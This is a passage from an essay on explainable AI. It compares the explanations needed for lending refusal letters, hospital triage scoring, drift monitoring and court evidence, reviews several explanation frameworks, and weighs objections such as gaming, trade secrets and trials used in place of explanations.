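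Another purpose was to discourage discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain their decisions may be more careful about them. But the letter is unlikely to expose discrimination, because the borrower, like the patient in group B whose predicted cost was too low, cannot see how the system treated anyone else.

### When two methods name different reasons

The lender can name both factors if its model uses only two, but with 50 it has to choose which to name, because the commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. What she learns then depends on how the lender chooses.

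The commentary, which predates modern machine learning, accepts two methods of selecting the reasons to give when a lender uses a scoring system, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose applicants overall average an income of 38 and two late payments, while those who only just passed average an income of 31.5 and one late payment.

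| Comparison group | Points lost on income | Points lost on late payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 × (38 − 30) = 16 | 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 | Income |
| Applicants who only just passed | 2 × (31.5 − 30) = 3 | 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 | Late payments |

Both calculations are correct. If the features are independent, their results are also the SHAP values for two different baselines, with the signs reversed. One explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other why she scored lower than someone who barely got a loan. The second is probably closer to what a refused borrower wants to know, but the commentary permits either.

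This disagreement is tolerable if the lender says which comparison it made, but it is more serious if one of the methods misdescribes the model. Suppose a different lender's model does not use income and refuses everyone with more than three late payments. Half of the applicants have low incomes. Of those, 40% have more than three late payments, compared with 10% of the rest, so the model refuses 25% of applicants overall.

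A version of SHAP that takes the correlation between features into account can give credit to a feature the system never scored. Suppose a low-income applicant has four late payments. If we learn her income first, her probability of refusal rises from 25% to 40%, and then to 100% when we learn her payment record. If we learn the record first, it rises straight to 100%, and her income adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, income gets 7.5 percentage points of credit and the payment record gets 67.5. A lender that turned these credits into a list of reasons would tell her that her income had counted against her, which would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored.

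A lender can catch this mistake by changing her income and running the model again, a test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The model still refuses her at any income, but it approves her if she has three late payments. But testing one factor at a time is not always enough. If a model refuses people who have either a low income or many late payments, and she has both, changing only one makes no difference. The lender would have to change both together to discover that both were reasons.

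Explanation methods often conflict, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Neither Regulation B nor the CJEU's judgment prescribes a way to resolve these conflicts, so a lender could run several methods and report whichever gives the least embarrassing reasons. To prevent this, the lender should choose a method before it makes any decisions and record the choice. It should also test the stated reasons on the model itself, because an untested explanation is a poor basis for a letter that has to be accurate. A post-hoc explanation that passes such tests can plausibly satisfy both sets of rules.

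### Evidence for a court

Weld and Bansal's legal reason also covers accidents. Suppose a car's software fails to brake and the car injures a cyclist. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the cyclist presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the cyclist shows a defect is likely.

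These presumptions weaken the argument that liability requires intelligible systems, because the cyclist could win without anybody discovering why the software failed. But they give manufacturers a reason to want explanations, since a company that can show what happened has a better chance of rebutting a presumption. The directive covers injury and damage to property, among other harms, but not the loss from a refused loan. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

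Discrimination cases require evidence about many decisions. In July 2026 Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls disproportionately on a protected group. Venable warns that private plaintiffs may still bring such claims under ECOA itself. States can also act. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* mentions a settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student lender, partly over AI models that could have led to disparate harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. An explanation of one refusal could not establish a pattern of disparate harm, so a court would need something more like the comparison of scores and outcomes by group that exposed the care-management algorithm.

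Colorado's law creates no private right to sue, but it sets out how courts may divide fault between the developer and the deployer in discrimination cases under state law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such a system, as Holland & Knight explain. A deployer that ignored the developer's warnings would therefore be in a weaker position than one that never received any, and both companies have reason to keep a copy of the instructions.

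### A reason that someone can contest

For the person affected, most of these rules call for a local explanation. It should name the factors that decided the case, in words the person can understand. It also has to be faithful, because a plausible but false reason can lead a borrower to pay off the wrong debt or challenge the wrong record. To help the person contest the decision, it should identify the data they could correct or the change that would have altered the result, as well as who can reconsider the case.

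Deployers need a broader account of the system's purpose and limitations, and regulators and courts need records. A lender should keep the applicant's data as of the day of the decision, the version of the model, the cutoff, the method that produced the reasons, and a copy of the letter. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, and Colorado's draft rules specified three years, according to Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026). The version of the model is easy to overlook, but if a lender retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version, nobody can test the reasons in the letter when an applicant challenges a refusal a year later.

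## How the explanations needed differ and conflict

The letter a lender must send a refused applicant would do little to help an engineer find a fault in the lender's model. The table compares the explanations that six of Weld and Bansal's reasons require. It leaves out the reason of wanting to learn from a system whose quality is not in doubt.

| Reason | Who asks | When | One output or the whole model | How faithful the account must be | What action follows | How to test that it worked |
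|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | People who know the system's purpose | Before use | Whole model | Exact about what the system predicts or optimises | Change the label or objective | Mix sound models with ones that have a planted wrong objective, and see which ones reviewers reject |
| Missing feature | Experts in the subject | Before use | Whole model, term by term | Exact about the sign and size of each effect | Add data, edit a term or restrict the use | Withhold a known cause from the training data and see whether experts find the distorted term |
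| Drift | Operators | Regularly during use | Many cases, old against new | Consistent from month to month | Find the cause, then retrain or repair | Count false alarms, and losses of accuracy that came without an alarm |
| User control | The user | After an unwanted output | One output | Must name a cause that the control really changes | Correct the inference | Compare later outputs with and without the correction |
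| Acceptance | The person facing the decision | At the time of the decision | One output | The main reason must be true, though lesser ones can go | Follow, check or refuse | Include wrong advice and count how often people follow it |
| Law | The person affected, a regulator or a court | After the decision | One output, with records of the whole | Accurate enough to survive a challenge | Correct the data, contest or appeal | Change the stated factors, rerun the model, and ask recipients what decided their case |

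How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. An attribution method that always overstates the effect of age by two points would still show correctly that the effect had risen by three points since January, so it could serve an operator watching for drift. But the same method could make a small negative effect look positive, and an expert looking for a missing feature would then see nothing odd.

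### One triage model, six requests

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to decide who sees a doctor at once. The developers trained it on old records to predict which patients doctors would admit to a ward. It gives each new arrival a score:

score = 0.5 × age + 25 × low oxygen + 15 × fast pulse + 8 × lives alone − 10 × kidney disease

Every feature except age is 1 or 0. Patients with 50 points or more go straight in, and the rest wait.

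Before the launch, the medical director asks what the score measures. She needs one sentence about the label: the score predicts whether doctors would have admitted the patient. She knows that doctors often admit people who have nobody to look after them at home. Two 58-year-olds with a fast pulse may be equally ill, but the one who lives with family scores 44 and waits, while the one who lives alone scores 52 and goes in. So she asks for a label closer to medical urgency.

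A kidney specialist reads the five terms and objects that the last one lowers the score for kidney disease, which makes many emergencies more dangerous. The hospital's kidney clinic used to treat these patients on the day they arrived, so few of them reached a ward, and the developers had no record of the clinic's work. The specialist needs to see the minus sign, because a chart that ranked the features by importance would have included kidney disease without showing the direction of its effect.

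Suppose the hospital starts using the formula anyway. Each month an engineer works out how many points each term adds for the average patient. In February, 20% of patients have low oxygen, so the low-oxygen term adds 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. In March the figure is 36%, and the term adds 9. The engineer discovers that the department's new sensors read too low and gets them recalibrated.

The screen that lists waiting patients also learns from each nurse's choices, and when scores are close, it moves the kind of patient she usually picks to the top. A nurse who has spent a week covering the children's bay will then see children at the top of her list. She needs to know that last week's choices put them there, and she needs a button to make the software disregard those choices. She should not be able to change the formula, because that would affect every other nurse's patients.

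A man of 44 arrives with a fast pulse and kidney disease. He lives with his wife, and his score is 22 + 15 − 10 = 27. He asks why he has to wait when a woman who came later has already gone in. The nurse tells him that his record shows normal oxygen and that a low reading would have sent him straight in, and he accepts this.

Four hours later he is much worse, and he complains. If no member of staff reviewed the order of patients, he may be able to use the European right to an explanation of automated decisions. In its letter, the hospital lists the data and states that a low oxygen reading would have raised his score to 52. He then finds that the ambulance crew had recorded low oxygen but nobody had copied it into the system, so he has grounds to contest the decision.

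The letter could leave out kidney disease altogether, because even without the deduction for it, he would have scored 37 and still waited. But that deduction is the fault the specialist found, and a letter that mentioned it might have led another doctor to find it too.

### Sorting by audience

Frameworks for choosing an explanation usually start from the people who will receive it. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, distinguish four communities: developers, theorists who study how AI works, ethicists (including lawyers, journalists and policymakers), and users. They borrow software engineering's distinction between verification, which checks that the developers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks that they built the right system. They associate verification with developers and theorists, who need explanations drawn from a model's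 internal workings, and validation with users and ethicists, for whom post-hoc explanations are often enough. They admit that this risks overgeneralising.

This division suits the engineer and the patient, but it could hide a wrong objective. A model that predicts ward admissions very accurately passes verification even if admissions are the wrong thing to predict. The medical director would catch this in validation, but only the developers can change the label, and under this division they would mostly be looking at the model's internals.

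Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that describing people by role conflates what they know with what they need. A category such as "consumers" of a model can include doctors and patients, who need different explanations. They therefore describe people by what they know from study (formal knowledge), from using tools (instrumental knowledge) and from experience (personal knowledge). Each kind of knowledge can be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. The kidney specialist has formal knowledge of the subject, while a patient who has lived with kidney disease for 20 years has personal knowledge of it and might object to the same term.

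Suresh and colleagues describe needs separately, on three levels. Understanding and trust are long-term goals. Below them are seven objectives, such as improving a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision, and then five immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. They applied this scheme to 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two of them coding each paper. Improving a model and justifying actions each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and understanding how a system uses one's data in six. The papers on these last two objectives mostly presented legal arguments for them rather than tools to meet them. Some papers also aimed to persuade users, but Suresh and colleagues left this out because it is the company's need, not that of the person who receives the explanation.

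Their scheme is better than a list of roles for finding someone who could notice a fault, and a list of reasons offers no equivalent. But a wrong objective, a missing feature and drift all fall largely under one of the scheme's objectives, to "debug or improve a model". In the triage example, each of these faults needed a different explanation, respectively a sentence about the label, a readable term with its sign, and a monthly comparison. Sorting by reason separates these explanations and also shows that one person may need several. The kidney specialist needs the whole formula before the launch, but a local explanation when treating a patient whom the model has assigned to wait.

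*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) instead sorts the need for explanation by situation: learning to use a system, being surprised by it during use, debugging it and validating it. In one example, a dishwasher does not carry out its owner's command because he earlier set a rule to save electricity in the evening. Explanations during use are for ordinary users and concern one case, while those for validation are for experts, concern the model in general and are needed outside normal operation. Monitoring for drift fits neither description, because an expert has to examine the model's general behaviour while people are using it.

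Even a good description of a need does not determine which method to use. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, find no clear mapping from needs to methods. People describe needs in the language of their work, researchers describe methods by their algorithms, and one property of a method may affect several needs. Vermeire and colleagues drafted a questionnaire about needs and an identity card for each method, and left an expert to judge which method fits in each case.

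### A scoresheet

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) offers a more practical tool, a one-page form that records whether the source code and training data are available and whether assessors can talk to the developers and to experts they trust. The form also covers how reliable the system's explanations are and why, whether people can find out how the system works and how well it works, and which questions about single outputs the system can answer. These questions include "why not?", "what if?" and "how to be?" (what would have to change to get a given result). A buyer could use the form to compare products, or a bank could use it to specify what a new lending system must explain.

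The form does not sort people into groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people often adopted the viewpoint of a role other than their own. Assessors must still identify who will use the explanations and for what, because a description adequate for someone with a robot at home may be inadequate for the agency that certifies the robot.

They filled in the form for six systems, two of which differed in a way that a single score would have hidden. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel suggestions, answered many kinds of question, but they found no information about any steps to ensure that its stated reasons were the real ones. A robot that serves coffee kept logs of what it did and why, so explanations would be reliable, but the developers had to put them together by hand.

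The triage formula could do very well on this form even though it would send kidney patients to the back of the queue. Its explanations are exact, and anyone can read the formula and use it to answer every "what if?" question. The form also has no box for whether users can correct the system or whether anyone will repeat the explanation after launch. Only its inventors had used the form when they published it, so it is unclear whether two assessors would fill it in the same way.

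### Short accounts and full ones

Weld and Bansal describe a central tension between concise explanations and accurate ones. They propose interactive explanations that let users ask for more detail until they are satisfied. This works for someone who already has doubts, but users will stop asking too early if an explanation persuades them without informing them. The man in the waiting room was satisfied with the first sentence, so he would never have reached the line about kidney disease.

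Giving everyone the full account also causes problems. Preece and colleagues warn that detail can overwhelm people, and that a heatmap of meaningless features may make a system seem alien. They suggest one explanation with three linked layers. If a camera has identified a gorilla, the first layer shows which parts of the picture mattered, the second names the gorilla's features in those parts, and the third gives examples showing that the system does not mistake people for gorillas.

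With layers, a patient and a specialist can use the same explanation but read different amounts of it. The hospital must derive the short version from the full one, because two separately written accounts could be inconsistent. It must also assign someone to read the bottom layer, because otherwise nobody would see the kidney term there.

### Gaming the criteria

An explanation that tells people how to get a different result may also tell them how to cheat. Suppose one triage patient in five lives alone, and doctors admit 40% of these patients and 30% of the others. The hospital publishes its formula, and half of the others start claiming to live alone. Of every 100 patients, 60 now make the claim, 20 of them truthfully. Doctors admit 8 of those 20 and 12 of the other 40, or 33% of everyone who makes the claim. The gap in admission rates between patients who make the claim and those who don't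 has fallen from ten percentage points to about three, but the formula still adds eight points for living alone. Publishing the formula for one reason has therefore caused concept drift, a fault that explanations given for another reason are meant to detect.

Weld and Bansal note that drift is common where people have an incentive to beat the system, as in online advertising and search rankings. But people who change their behaviour in response to an explanation are not always gaming the system. A borrower who learns that late payments count against her and starts paying on time has probably become a better risk. The danger of gaming is greatest for features that people can easily fake and that correlate with the outcome without causing it. A hospital could check such claims or drop the feature. Either would protect the model better than secrecy and leave the hospital free to explain its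 decisions.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Even a short explanation can disclose a simple model. The refused borrower in the earlier example learned that she would have got the loan with an income of €36,000 and her four late payments, or with her actual income of €30,000 and none. If a rival knows that the lender uses a straight-line formula with only these two features, it can work out the whole approval rule from those two points. An applicant needs an income of €30,000 plus €1,500 for each late payment. With 50 features, the same letter would reveal very little. Lenders whose models are easiest to explain therefore risk the most by explaining them. However, European courts and authorities, not the lenders, decide how far secrecy can limit an explanation.

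Explanations can also conflict with other people's privacy. The man in the waiting room wanted to know why a particular woman had gone in before him, but a complete answer would have revealed her medical condition. The nurse avoided this by comparing him with an imaginary patient who had low oxygen. Explanations that cite similar past cases can also breach privacy, since the people in those cases may be recognisable.

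*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines these objections to full transparency and adds that disclosure may achieve little, because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque even to people with access to them. All of these objections are strongest against publishing everything. An auditor bound to secrecy could examine the whole triage model and its data, while each patient received only the reasons for the decision in their own case.

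### Trials instead of explanations

Explanation may be the wrong remedy altogether. For every reason in the table, something else might work instead, such as a trial, an audit of outcomes, new labels or an appeal to a human.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine. He argues that people expect experts to explain their advice because they are thinking of fields such as structural engineering, where an engineer knows the relevant causes well enough to say why a bridge will stand. But doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that such treatments work justifies their use.

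London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer returns, which trials eventually showed to be false. He considers it dangerous to prefer a less accurate model just because people can understand it. He wants hospitals to test each system on the exact task it will perform, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, forbid untested uses, and keep auditing it. In his view, the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and it would be a mistake to use it for a different question.

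One reply is that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well. Suppose an opaque model is right in 90 cases out of 100, a readable one is right in 86, and doctors follow all of the opaque model's advice. The readable model leads to better decisions if doctors catch and correct more than four of its 14 errors without rejecting any good advice. Doctors might manage this, but the experiments on apartment prices and on reviews give little reason to assume they would. London's trials would settle this, since they could compare doctors using one model with doctors using the other.

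A better reply is that a trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of triage patients have kidney disease, and the deduction doubles their risk of serious harm from 5% to 10%. A trial in which the model ranked 1,000 patients would include about 20 of them, and two would probably come to harm instead of one, a difference nobody would notice. The specialist found the fault by reading one line, and could then tell the researchers which patients to study. London opposes a general requirement that medical AI be explainable, but his argument is compatible with a hospital using explanations to decide what to test.

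### The double-standard charge

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) raise a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that people demand more of machines than of one another. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons may not be what caused it. The officer may have disliked the applicant's clothes and made up a respectable reason afterwards without realising it. Courts and officials nevertheless accept such reasons without asking for a description of the officer's brain.

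Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to rules that require access to a system's inner workings. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explanations in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday, the useful explanation is that she wants to save for a house. They think algorithms should give explanations at a comparable level, with only the significant reasons and a contrast with the alternative. They criticise a House of Lords committee for wanting to delay systems that cannot fully explain decisions that substantially affect someone's life. They argue that such delays could keep the best systems out of the fields with most to gain.

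Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second is doubtful even if the first is true, since the opacity of loan officers might be a reason to demand more transparency from both loan officers and AI.

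Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. A higher standard has practical grounds. A nurse with a mistaken belief about kidney disease affects her own patients, and a colleague may disagree with her, whereas the formula makes the same mistake with everyone. The formula is also easier to examine, because an engineer can rerun a case with one feature changed, but nobody can make a nurse forget a patient and judge him again.

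The charge is strongest when an explanation is meant to justify a decision. The man in the waiting room needed the sort of reason a good nurse would give, and a description of how a neural network works would not have helped him. The charge is weak against the engineer or the kidney specialist, because they were looking for something to repair, and it does not matter whether a human could have met the same demand.

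### Where a substitute is enough

Fresh labels are usually better than an explanation for detecting drift, because they reveal losses of accuracy that no comparison of attributions can detect. An explanation is useful for finding the cause once drift has been detected, or before labels are available if outcomes take years to arrive. An outcome audit can replace an explanation of the objective if somebody has recorded a measure closer to the system's purpose. The triage hospital could check which patients got worse while they waited, but somebody would first have to doubt that ward admissions are the right measure.

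Substitutes for explanation work least well when a feature is missing. Ordinary test data reflect the same unrecorded treatment as the training data, so a good score doesn't rule out the problem. A decisive trial would have to delay treatment for some kidney patients to see what happened to them, which no hospital should do.

Users who are willing to give feedback on many outputs can control a system without an explanation. The nurse could ignore the children at the top of her list until the software stopped putting them there. Whether acceptance requires an explanation depends on what acceptance means. A good record in trials is a sound basis for following a system's advice, and people may be more willing to use a system if they can adjust its output, but neither gives a patient the reason that a surgeon owes him.

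An appeal to a human can correct a decision without explaining it, and in an emergency the correction matters more than a letter of explanation. If a nurse had measured the man's oxygen again after ten minutes, he would not have needed to know how the formula worked. But a reviewer who looks only at the same record will reach the same result. To challenge the record, the man has to know that the oxygen reading decided his case. An appeal alone also does not satisfy a law that requires reasons.
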